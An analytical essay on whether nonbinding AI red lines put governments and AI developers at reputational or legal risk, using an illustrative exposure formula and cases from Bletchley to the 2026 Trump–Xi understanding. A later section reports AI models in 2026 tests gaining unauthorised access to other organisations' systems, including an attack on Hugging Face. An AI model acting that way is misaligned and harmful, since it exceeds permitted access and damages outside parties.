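Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI is the closest the United States and China came to a red line in 2026. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

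### Calculating the exposure

How much reputation a government puts at stake depends on whether others see it cross the line, whether they accept that it broke its promise, and how much more it then loses because it had promised. Multiplying these gives

exposure = chance that others see the crossing × chance that they accept it as a breach × extra loss from having promised.

This formula is a way to organize the factors, not a result from the literature, and the numbers below are invented. The chance of acceptance applies once others have seen the red line crossed.

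Suppose the extra loss is 10. One government promises not to build AI systems for attacking other countries' power grids, then builds one in secret. If others have a 30 percent chance of finding out, and a 50 percent chance of then agreeing that this broke the promise, the exposure is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5. Another government promises not to use AI to score its citizens' behaviour, then introduces a national scoring scheme. If others have a 95 percent chance of noticing, and a 90 percent chance of then agreeing that this broke the promise, the exposure is 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55. That is almost six times as much, although the two promises were equally serious.

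The table shows how the exposure would change if negotiators improved one part of the agreement at a time.

| Change to the agreement | Secret programme | Public scoring scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 8.55 |
| Extra loss rises from 10 to 20 | 3.0 | 17.1 |
| Chance of discovery rises to 0.6 | 3.0 | No change |
| Chance of acceptance rises to 0.9 | 2.7 | No change |
| Discovery rises to 0.6 and acceptance to 0.9 | 5.4 | No change |

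Turning the text into a treaty would roughly double the extra loss, since in the earlier worked example a government lost about twice as much by breaking a treaty as by breaking a nonbinding text. For the secret programme, better monitoring and clearer wording together add more than a treaty would. For the scoring scheme, discovery and acceptance are already close to certain, so only a larger loss makes much difference. A red line's legal form therefore matters most for conduct that everyone can already see, while the main need with a secret programme is a way to find out about it.

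Secret programmes also tend to come to light late. If discovery takes five years and the annual discount factor is 0.8, an exposure of 1.5 is discounted to about 0.5 when the government decides to cross the line. The leader who made that decision may have left office by the time the programme is discovered.

The extra loss is the hardest of the three to estimate because, as with the declaration against executing juvenile offenders, much of the anger would come even without a promise. Campaigners tend to choose red lines against acts that are terrible in themselves, such as letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon, and a promise adds least to the blame for those acts. It can add more at an earlier stage, such as when a state connects an AI system to launch controls. That step kills nobody by itself, but foreign governments would have much stronger grounds to complain if the state had promised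 not to take it.

The same is true of procedural promises. Few people would be angry with a government for failing to tell its rivals about an accident at an AI laboratory, unless it had promised to.

### What earlier texts put at stake

Applied to the main texts of 2023 and 2024, the formula gives low values, though not always for the same reason.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that advanced AI has the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their commitments were much weaker. They resolved "to work together" and agreed to develop national policies while recognising that "our approaches may differ". It is hard to think of anything a government could do that others would clearly accept as a breach of these commitments, so the signatories face almost no reputational risk, however much they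 value their reputations.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union named AI capabilities that could pose severe risks, such as helping non-state groups to develop biological weapons or evading human oversight. These resemble the red lines that campaigners want, but instead of promising to prohibit systems with such capabilities, the ministers promised to work on identifying thresholds of severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The statement from that summit contained no thresholds. The omission was public, yet the governments seem to have suffered little for it. A commitment worded as an ambition is hard to break, because a government can always say that it tried.

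The United States drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. The version Washington published in February 2023 contained a red line that states should maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version that other states endorsed from November 2023 left it out. Those states agreed, for example, that states should have "appropriate safeguards" against failures, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each state judges for itself what is appropriate, and its armed forces hold most of the evidence. Endorsing states also undertake to release information about how they carry out the measures, but again only what is appropriate.

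The removal of the nuclear sentence is consistent with a clear prohibition having discouraged some governments from signing, but it doesn't prove it. Britain, France and the United States had already made the same commitment publicly in 2022, and Washington may have wanted to keep nuclear policy out of a general text.

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe this as an agreement that AI should never make such decisions. The wording is weaker, since affirming a need is not quite promising to meet it, and a leader could retain the final decision while relying heavily on an AI system's advice. Still, this is the most precise of the four texts, and two heads of state endorsed it.

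The promise is weak because outsiders cannot see a breach. Suppose the two leaders' rank triples the extra loss to 30, and observers would recognise a clear breach as one nine times in ten. If they have only a 5 percent chance of discovering a breach, the exposure is 0.05 × 0.9 × 30 = 1.35, slightly less than for the secret programme. Biden also left office two months later, so the American half of the promise soon depended on whether his successor felt bound by it.

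Trump's understanding with Xi in Shenzhen suggests that the principle survived the change of government and now covers more than nuclear weapons, but the wording became less clear. Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. An air defence battery that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would break the first rule but probably not the second. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". If either army deployed such a battery, its government could cite whichever version it had not broken.

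The leaders could have put the understanding in writing. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence dates from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 meeting, so repeating it took little negotiation, but a new sentence about AI would have needed much more.

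| Text | Precision | Would others see a breach? | Who made the promise | Reporting on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Very low | There is almost nothing to breach | Government representatives | None |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Low | Rarely | Governments | Each state decides what to release |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Low, though it names dangerous capabilities | Yes, but only a missed ambition | Ministers | None |
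| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Moderate | Almost never | Heads of state | None |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Low, because the accounts differ | Rarely | Heads of state, as a minister reported it | None announced |

### Why governments refuse to sign

Governments sometimes refuse to sign nonbinding texts. They would have little reason to refuse if signing put nothing at stake, so signing must sometimes have a downside for them. It is less clear whether that downside is a risk to their reputation.

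In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. By this account, Britain refused because the statement was too weak, rather than because signing would put its reputation at risk. Some critics suspected that London wanted to please the new administration in Washington, which the government denied.

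The Paris statement prohibited nothing, so neither government could easily have broken it, and the fear of being caught in a breach explains little. Both seem more likely to have cared about what signing or refusing would signal that week. Governments can also worry that others will later use a vague text against them, in a dispute or in negotiations on a stricter text, as Shaffer and Pollack's account of soft law would suggest.

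China's refusal in 2024 is harder to explain by exposure. That September, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a blueprint for military AI that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but didn't endorse it. Two months later, Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden, so the nuclear line can't have been the obstacle. Beijing may have disliked other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, the one government whose promise it wanted in return.

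Neither Britain nor France signed the September 2026 call, but both signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. In September, the leaders had called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and a possible international institution. In Paris, the developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and nobody mentioned a new institution. The two governments appear to have been waiting for softer terms.

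But a simpler explanation is that governments like texts they helped to write, and a missing signature may only mean that nobody asked for it. France convened the November meeting, and Britain wants to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Fifteen of the countries whose leaders signed in September, including Germany and Australia, are not among the Paris signatories, though they probably did not find the softer text too demanding.

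The American position in November 2026 is the most informative. On the day he met Xi, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Days earlier, his government had joined eight others in an effort to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026). Washington seems willing to join agreements that burden a rival, but not ones that might burden American developers.

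A government that refuses to sign a nonbinding text because complying would be a burden must expect some penalty for not complying. If it expected none, it could sign, collect the credit and regulate nobody, so a dislike of regulation alone does not explain the refusal. This is the best argument that refusals are evidence of exposure to such penalties. It fails if the government's own supporters would punish it merely for signing, which is quite possible for an administration that has campaigned against global rules.

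Poorer countries may hesitate for a different reason. Renata Dwan, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, tells Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some developing countries asked whether rich ones were using safety to keep the technology from them. A government with that worry is concerned about access to AI models, not its reputation, and a nonbinding text would reassure it only partly. Dwan now sees more agreement that states should discuss safety.

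None of these governments, except perhaps China in 2024, refused a text that clearly prohibited something, because hardly any such texts exist. The refusals are therefore stronger evidence that governments lose something by signing a soft text than that they lose something by breaking one.

### Critics and proponents

Some critics expect nonbinding texts to restrain nobody. After the September call, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, argued that politicians were losing control of companies rather than of a technology. He said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that governments should use existing European law and laws against hacking now. He told a news agency that the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end irresponsible behaviour (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern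 strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

His advice would work only where a government has jurisdiction over the developer and wants to act against it. The advice does little about a government's own military or intelligence programmes, which the nuclear and military red lines address.

Critics could find better support in a text the campaigners cite, the recommendation that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. It rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. This is an actual red line, and large surveillance systems are hard to hide. China adopted it too, though its police use facial recognition very widely. But governments can say that their own systems are ordinary policing, and no body decides whether they are right. If the chance of discovery is 0.9 but the chance that others accept the conduct as a breach is only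 0.1, the exposure is 0.9, less than for the secret programme.

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines reply to doubters with historical examples, mostly treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which support the case for a treaty more than the case for a nonbinding text. The only clearly nonbinding declaration on their list is the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which they credit with establishing a crucial norm. The General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, which permitted the cloning of human embryos for research, voted against it and did not change its policy. No government is known to have cloned a person since then, but few had wanted to, so compliance involved little change in behaviour, and the declaration was ineffective where states disagreed with it.

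That vote also bears on the campaign's proposal for a General Assembly resolution. A majority can adopt a resolution without the votes of the states most likely to cross the line, and a state that votes against it breaks no promise if it later crosses the line.

The experiments on climate pledges give proponents a better argument, because in them a nonbinding promise changed which policies voters supported. A published red line could similarly give legislators, officials and journalists a sentence to quote against their own government. That might be enough to stop an army from removing human operators from a weapon to save money, but probably not if its leaders believed that removing them would decide a war.

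Proponents and critics disagree less than they appear to. The organisers want verification and an independent body, and see a political statement mainly as a way to start treaty negotiations. The French version of their appeal asks for a political agreement ("accord politique"), while the English one asks simply for an agreement. Spielkamp thinks treaty negotiations will come too late.

Critics are right that the existing texts put little at stake, mostly because governments made vague promises about things that others can't see. A treaty with the same words and no inspections would have much the same problem. The record on AI can't yet show whether a clear nonbinding prohibition on visible conduct would hold. A dispute would provide evidence. If one army fielded an autonomous weapon and other governments cited the Shenzhen understanding when they objected, the understanding would have made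 crossing the line more damaging for that army's government, but not if they objected only to the weapon.

### What would raise the exposure, and who would still sign

Negotiators could make acceptance more likely by describing the prohibited act in terms outsiders can check and naming somebody to judge disputed cases. "No AI system may transmit a launch order" leaves less to argue about than "AI must remain under human control". But a government that accepts a precise rule today may find next year that the rule bans something useful, or that rivals have built a system just outside the definition. A judge can also rule wrongly, so not every government that hesitates will be planning to cheat.

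Even supporters find it politically difficult to settle who the judge should be. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president and one of the leaders behind the September call, would personally like a new body within the UN, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He and his co-organiser left its form open so as not to put off governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek news report. They also chose not to ask for a slowdown in AI development. They weakened the text in the hope that the United States and China would eventually join.

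Raising the chance of discovery requires inspection, reporting or informants, and this is where governments have the most to protect. The planned AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing shows the difficulties on a small scale. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

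A duty to notify has an advantage over most red lines because the victim may discover the breach without any inspection. Triolo's example of an incident that might require notification is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in the other country. If Chinese engineers traced such an intrusion to an American developer and no warning had come, Beijing would know that something had gone wrong, but Washington could say it hadn't known about the intrusion. That excuse is much weaker if American companies must report such incidents to their government, so domestic reporting rules affect how much the international promise puts at stake.

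The extra reputational loss from breaking a red line is greater when heads of government sign one published text than when a minister describes a conversation on television. It also lasts longer if each new government restates the promise, since it would then be harder to argue that the promise belonged to its predecessor. Leaders may resist these steps because publicity creates opponents at home. An oral understanding lets each side describe it to suit its domestic audience, as both sides did in Shenzhen.

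All these improvements make signing less attractive to the governments most likely to cross the line. Suppose ten governments could cross it. A loose text that all ten sign, with an exposure of 1.5 each, puts 15 in total at stake. A strict text with an exposure of 5.4 each puts 16.2 at stake even if only three sign. But the total can be misleading. If only the United States and China will be able to cross the line in the next few years, a strict text that both refuse puts nothing at stake for the governments able to cross it, however many others sign.

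Negotiators who want states to sign and to put their reputations at risk could start with promises that would already be fairly easy to check, such as notifying the other side of an intrusion or publishing the rules that keep humans in the nuclear chain of command. A state could publish false rules, but others could recognise that specific lie as a breach more easily than they could recognise a failure to keep AI under control.

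## What a nonbinding AI red line puts at stake for AI developers

Companies build most of the AI systems that red lines are meant to restrain, so a government may make a promise that only a company can keep. If an American developer hid an intrusion that the United States had promised to report to China, the United States would lose China's trust, but the developer would have broken no promise of its own. The developer would lose something only if its government punished it or it had made a pledge too.

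A company's own pledge also works differently from a state's. A company usually writes its pledge alone, so no partner can respond to a breach by ending its own compliance. But customers and regulators can sue a company over what it told the public, even if it never meant the statement to be binding, while a court is unlikely to hear a complaint that a state ignored a nonbinding declaration.

### Who can penalise a developer

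Customers are the largest audience, but many safety pledges matter little to them. A firm that buys a coding assistant wants to know whether it works and whether it might damage the firm's systems. If the developer published a safety report a month late, the firm learns almost nothing about either. Downs and Jones argue that a state has a separate reputation for each kind of agreement, and this seems to apply to companies too.

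Investors care about anything that threatens revenue or invites lawsuits. Their influence grows when a company goes public, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. In October 2026, OpenAI was preparing to go public, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Staff are often the only people who can see a breach inside a lab, and experienced researchers can take their skills to a rival. Governments can investigate and fine a developer, or buy from somebody else.

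To estimate a developer's exposure, we can repeat the calculation for governments for each audience and add the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer promises to let outsiders test every model before release, then skips the test once. If customers have a 30 percent chance of noticing and a 50 percent chance of then accepting it as a breach, and the extra loss is 4, they add 0.6 to the expected loss. Investors, at 80 percent, 50 percent and 2, add 0.8. A regulator with the power to fine, at 80 percent, 50 percent and 20, adds 8. The total is 9.4, or 1.4 if the regulator cannot fine. The example shows why the legal setting may matter more for a company's pledge than its wording or publicity.

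### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have people probe their models for dangerous capabilities, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to report publicly on what their models could do, but none of the commitments prohibited anything.

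*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on each. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the study's cut-off date. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

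A company could score zero without breaking its promise. It earned a point only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A developer may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, and some of the companies that scored zero largely don't develop models. The study therefore measures how much compliance outsiders can confirm, which is useful for a theory of reputation because people can't distrust a company for a breach they can't detect.

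The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, all scored at least 60 percent, but they may already have been testing their models before they signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they did, partly to show whether they had changed course. The White House did not set up such reporting, and the commitments carried no penalty, so a company with a low score risked little more than embarrassment.

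### Seoul and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, come closer to a red line. Each company promised to publish a framework that sets thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can avoid a breach by moving them.

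The main public dispute has concerned a lesser promise, to be open about testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the usual name for a report on a model's safety tests. PauseAI (2025), a campaign group, later called this a breach of the Seoul commitments in an open letter that 60 British parliamentarians backed. According to PauseAI's timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental". Google published one some weeks later, which critics found sparse.

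Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told *Fortune* (2025) that Google had made similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023 and under a G7 code of conduct. Three pledges therefore covered the same report. A Google spokesperson told *Fortune* in August that the company was keeping its public commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. But Google had told *Time* that it gave the institute the model only after the release.

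The Seoul text helped Google's defence because it calls for input from independent evaluators "as appropriate". The British government, which had co-hosted the summit, did not take a side. When asked in July about Google's compliance, a minister replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She announced no penalty. The visible consequences were some bad press, a parliamentary question and the letter.

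Google also attracted more criticism than some companies that had published no more. Fortune noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. Google DeepMind is based in London, which made it an obvious target for British politicians. Under Guzman's theory, another possible reason is that a breach damages a trusted party more than a distrusted one. If so, a company with a good safety record puts more at stake than a careless rival when both sign the same text.

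### A pledge that its author withdrew

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic openly withdrew the pledge rather than breaking it, much as a state gives notice before leaving a treaty, so nobody who relied on the old text could claim that the company had deceived them about the new one. But a pledge is worth less from the start if its author can withdraw it before it becomes inconvenient, and other developers' pledges also lose value if observers expect them to do the same. The new condition resembles the reciprocity of SALT II, which each superpower observed only as long as the other did. Anthropic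 will hold back only if doing so doesn't let a rival overtake it.

It is hard to find a commercial penalty for dropping the pledge. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, which suggests that any loss of customers was small compared with the growth in demand. This doesn't prove that dropping the pledge did no harm, because revenue might otherwise have grown faster, and few buyers of AI services would have known about the change.

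### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord says each company should have four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it names no agency to supervise it and sets no penalties.

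The accord's wording makes a breach almost impossible to establish. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly. The article also calls the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

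Two months later, the companies accepted deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that they had agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and had committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim" to have a board committee meet by the second date. A missed deadline is much easier to recognise than a failure to hold a belief, so the companies now have more at stake than when they signed the accord. The auditors' independence and the content of the standards will matter more than the dates, and the White House had not publicly settled either.

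A company risks little when the terms are secret, as a separate arrangement shows. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government can examine the most advanced models before their release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The government kept the rulebook private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and a coalition asked it to publish the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until it does, customers, investors and foreign governments can't tell whether a developer has kept to the rules. Only officials in Washington can, and they may prefer not to embarrass an American company.

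### Harm and broken promises

No late model card or withdrawn pledge was shown to have harmed anyone outside the companies. In 2026, however, AI models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during security tests. In September, OpenAI reported that its models had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites but said they had not compromised them (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke of "80 known incidents" at OpenAI (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

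Bonta announced an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

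Not all of this can be attributed to the incidents, let alone to broken promises. The FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to a source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. An attack on another company would have caused an outcry even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety. The table sorts the cases by whether critics alleged a broken promise and whether outsiders suffered harm.

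| Case | Broken promise alleged? | Harm to outsiders? | Visible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, 2025 | Yes | None shown | Open letter, parliamentary question |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | No, the company withdrew it | None shown | Press coverage |
| OpenAI's risk assessments, 2026 | Yes | None shown | A watchdog's complaint |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Investigation, subpoena and lawsuit |

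In the third case, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, but had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In these four cases, harm brought far heavier consequences than a broken promise alone. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the harmful one was also the most widely reported. But the comparison is a reason not to treat the lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence that voluntary pledges bind companies tightly.

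Bonta's lawsuit shows more directly what the promise added. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper oversight, which doesn't depend on any promise. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant supervision, and that this was untrue. Without those assurances, OpenAI would still have faced the nuisance argument and the loss from the attack, but not the allegation that it misled the public.

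According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI objected that the lawsuit seemed to target it alone for a problem common to all the leading developers, and listed the reports and safeguards it had produced since July. It had already called the hack a warning shot. In Tingley and Tomz's experiments, a government that admitted fault won back much of the public support it had lost. No one has measured this effect for OpenAI, and a company's admission of fault can also be used against it in court.

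OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it later delayed a new model over safety concerns. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks, six months after dropping its general pledge to pause. A developer may therefore pause without having pledged to, so a pause alone is weak evidence that a pledge worked.

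AI developers kept bringing in money in the meantime, as far as the available figures show. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and, citing unnamed sources, near $70 billion at the end of September. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited in L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Investors had probably committed much of that before the July attack, so the total is weak evidence of how they reacted to it.

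### How a soft pledge acquires legal force

Deception law is the oldest route. American consumer protection law forbids companies to mislead the public, in voluntary statements as well as contracts. The FTC has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, the FTC asks for both marketing materials and documents about incidents, which would let it compare the companies' claims with their conduct.

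State attorneys general have similar powers. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October, mostly over its claims that ChatGPT was safe for children and other vulnerable users, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Arkansas also wants a court to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has better safeguards. If Arkansas won, OpenAI would face a binding red line it had never offered, even though it had only advertised its product as safe.

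California is seeking up to $2,500 from OpenAI for each violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. A thousand would come to $2.5 million, which OpenAI would barely notice, but a million would come to $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the disputed practices and wants a judge to order changes, the Associated Press reported. No court had ruled on these claims by early December.

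Deception law doesn't punish silence, and it covers claims about present conduct better than promises about the future. If a company says "We monitor every test", investigators can check whether that was true when the company said it. But a company that writes "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" and later changes its mind may not have deceived anyone at the time of writing. A red line is usually a promise about the future, so it is harder to enforce through deception law than an ordinary claim about security.

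State safety laws fill part of that gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As passed, it requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that developers design the safeguards because they have most of the technical knowledge, and the state checks whether their claims are true.

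SB 53 thus gives a company's own document nearly the force of law, but the company still decides much of its content. According to Ziosi, how detailed the frameworks should be is still an open question. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's risk assessments relies on SB 53. The first page of Bonta's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead. That page doesn't include his reason, but he may have thought the older laws carried heavier penalties or that violations of them were easier to prove in court.

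The law was still changing in late 2026. New York and Illinois had adopted similar frameworks, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The White House had proposed overriding state AI laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal as not enacted as of July. If Congress adopted it, voluntary pledges in the United States would lose much of their legal backing, and regulators would account for less of developers' exposure.

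The European Union's AI Act takes a third approach, imposing duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models whether or not they promise anything. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

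The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the code. But a signatory that ignores the code loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act, and it has already accepted that the code describes adequate conduct. Signing therefore makes a breach of the Act easier to prove, though it creates no new duty. This may explain why a company would refuse to sign even when the Act already applies to it.

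The fourth route is a purchase contract. If a government writes a developer's safety pledge into the terms of sale, it can cancel the contract or claim damages when the developer breaks the pledge, remedies that no declaration between states provides. But a buyer can also press a developer to drop its pledge. In February 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. This is the clearest loss that a company's own pledge caused it in any of these cases. The theory of reputation for compliance predicts the opposite, since Anthropic showed that its word was reliable.

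Anthropic's loss was immediate, while any gain is hard to measure. It may have gained trust with other customers, or with staff who cared about those limits, as a defender of the theory could argue. A developer that sells to armies can therefore expect losses from keeping some red lines as well as from breaking them.

### Do companies respond with vaguer pledges?

The loss avoidance theory predicts that parties will weaken a promise when they expect to break it sometimes and the penalties are heavy. As the legal routes to a penalty multiply, companies should then write vaguer pledges, or fewer. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect and first exposed it to a state penalty for failing to follow its own framework. The accord of September 2026 was less detailed than the commitments of 2023, and the companies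 signed it during federal and state investigations.

There are simpler explanations in both cases. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with revenue in the tens of billions, and the exception in Anthropic's new policy concerns competitors, not courts. The White House that hosted the accord wanted light regulation, and Trump had said that he would "only encourage AI". Companies also wrote vaguely before the legal risk grew, so that risk can't explain the earlier wording. The 2023 commitments, for example, first applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and for companies that joined later, to models more powerful than their own best one. In 2025, Google and OpenAI could each argue that a particular release wasn't the kind of model that needed a full report.

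Some of the evidence points the other way. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that wanted only to limit its own losses would have asked for less. But a law also binds rivals, so unlike a voluntary pledge, it removes the fear that a careful developer will fall behind a careless one. OpenAI also made the request in the month that Bonta announced his investigation, when a cooperative attitude was more useful than usual. Either motive would be enough to explain the request. The deadlines that the accord's signatories accepted in December also suggest that pledges can become more precise under scrutiny.

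The theory is also a poor fit for a text that one company writes alone. Guzman's argument depends on two parties who both prefer a weaker promise because the penalty for breaking a stronger one would be wasted. A company that softens its own framework has no partner whose gains it needs to weigh. It is protecting itself, which is the easy-exit explanation that Guzman mostly rejected for states. People who might have wanted a stronger promise, such as the public or a rival's customers, had no say in it.

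Researchers could test whether legal risk makes companies write vaguer frameworks. SB 53 requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework. If legal risk does lead to vaguer writing, those developers' frameworks should have lost precise thresholds and firm verbs since January 2026, while the frameworks of smaller companies that publish voluntarily should have changed less. The comparison would be rough, because large developers also face more competition at the frontier and more press attention.

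Silence would be harder to detect than vagueness. Under deception law, an attorney general has more statements to check when a company publishes a detailed account of its safeguards, and none when it publishes nothing. But the same silent company scores zero under Wang and colleagues' method. Laws that require publication prevent companies from saying nothing, but they can't make a company promise more than it wants to. A developer that fears the consequences of a red line can comply with SB 53 without drawing one.
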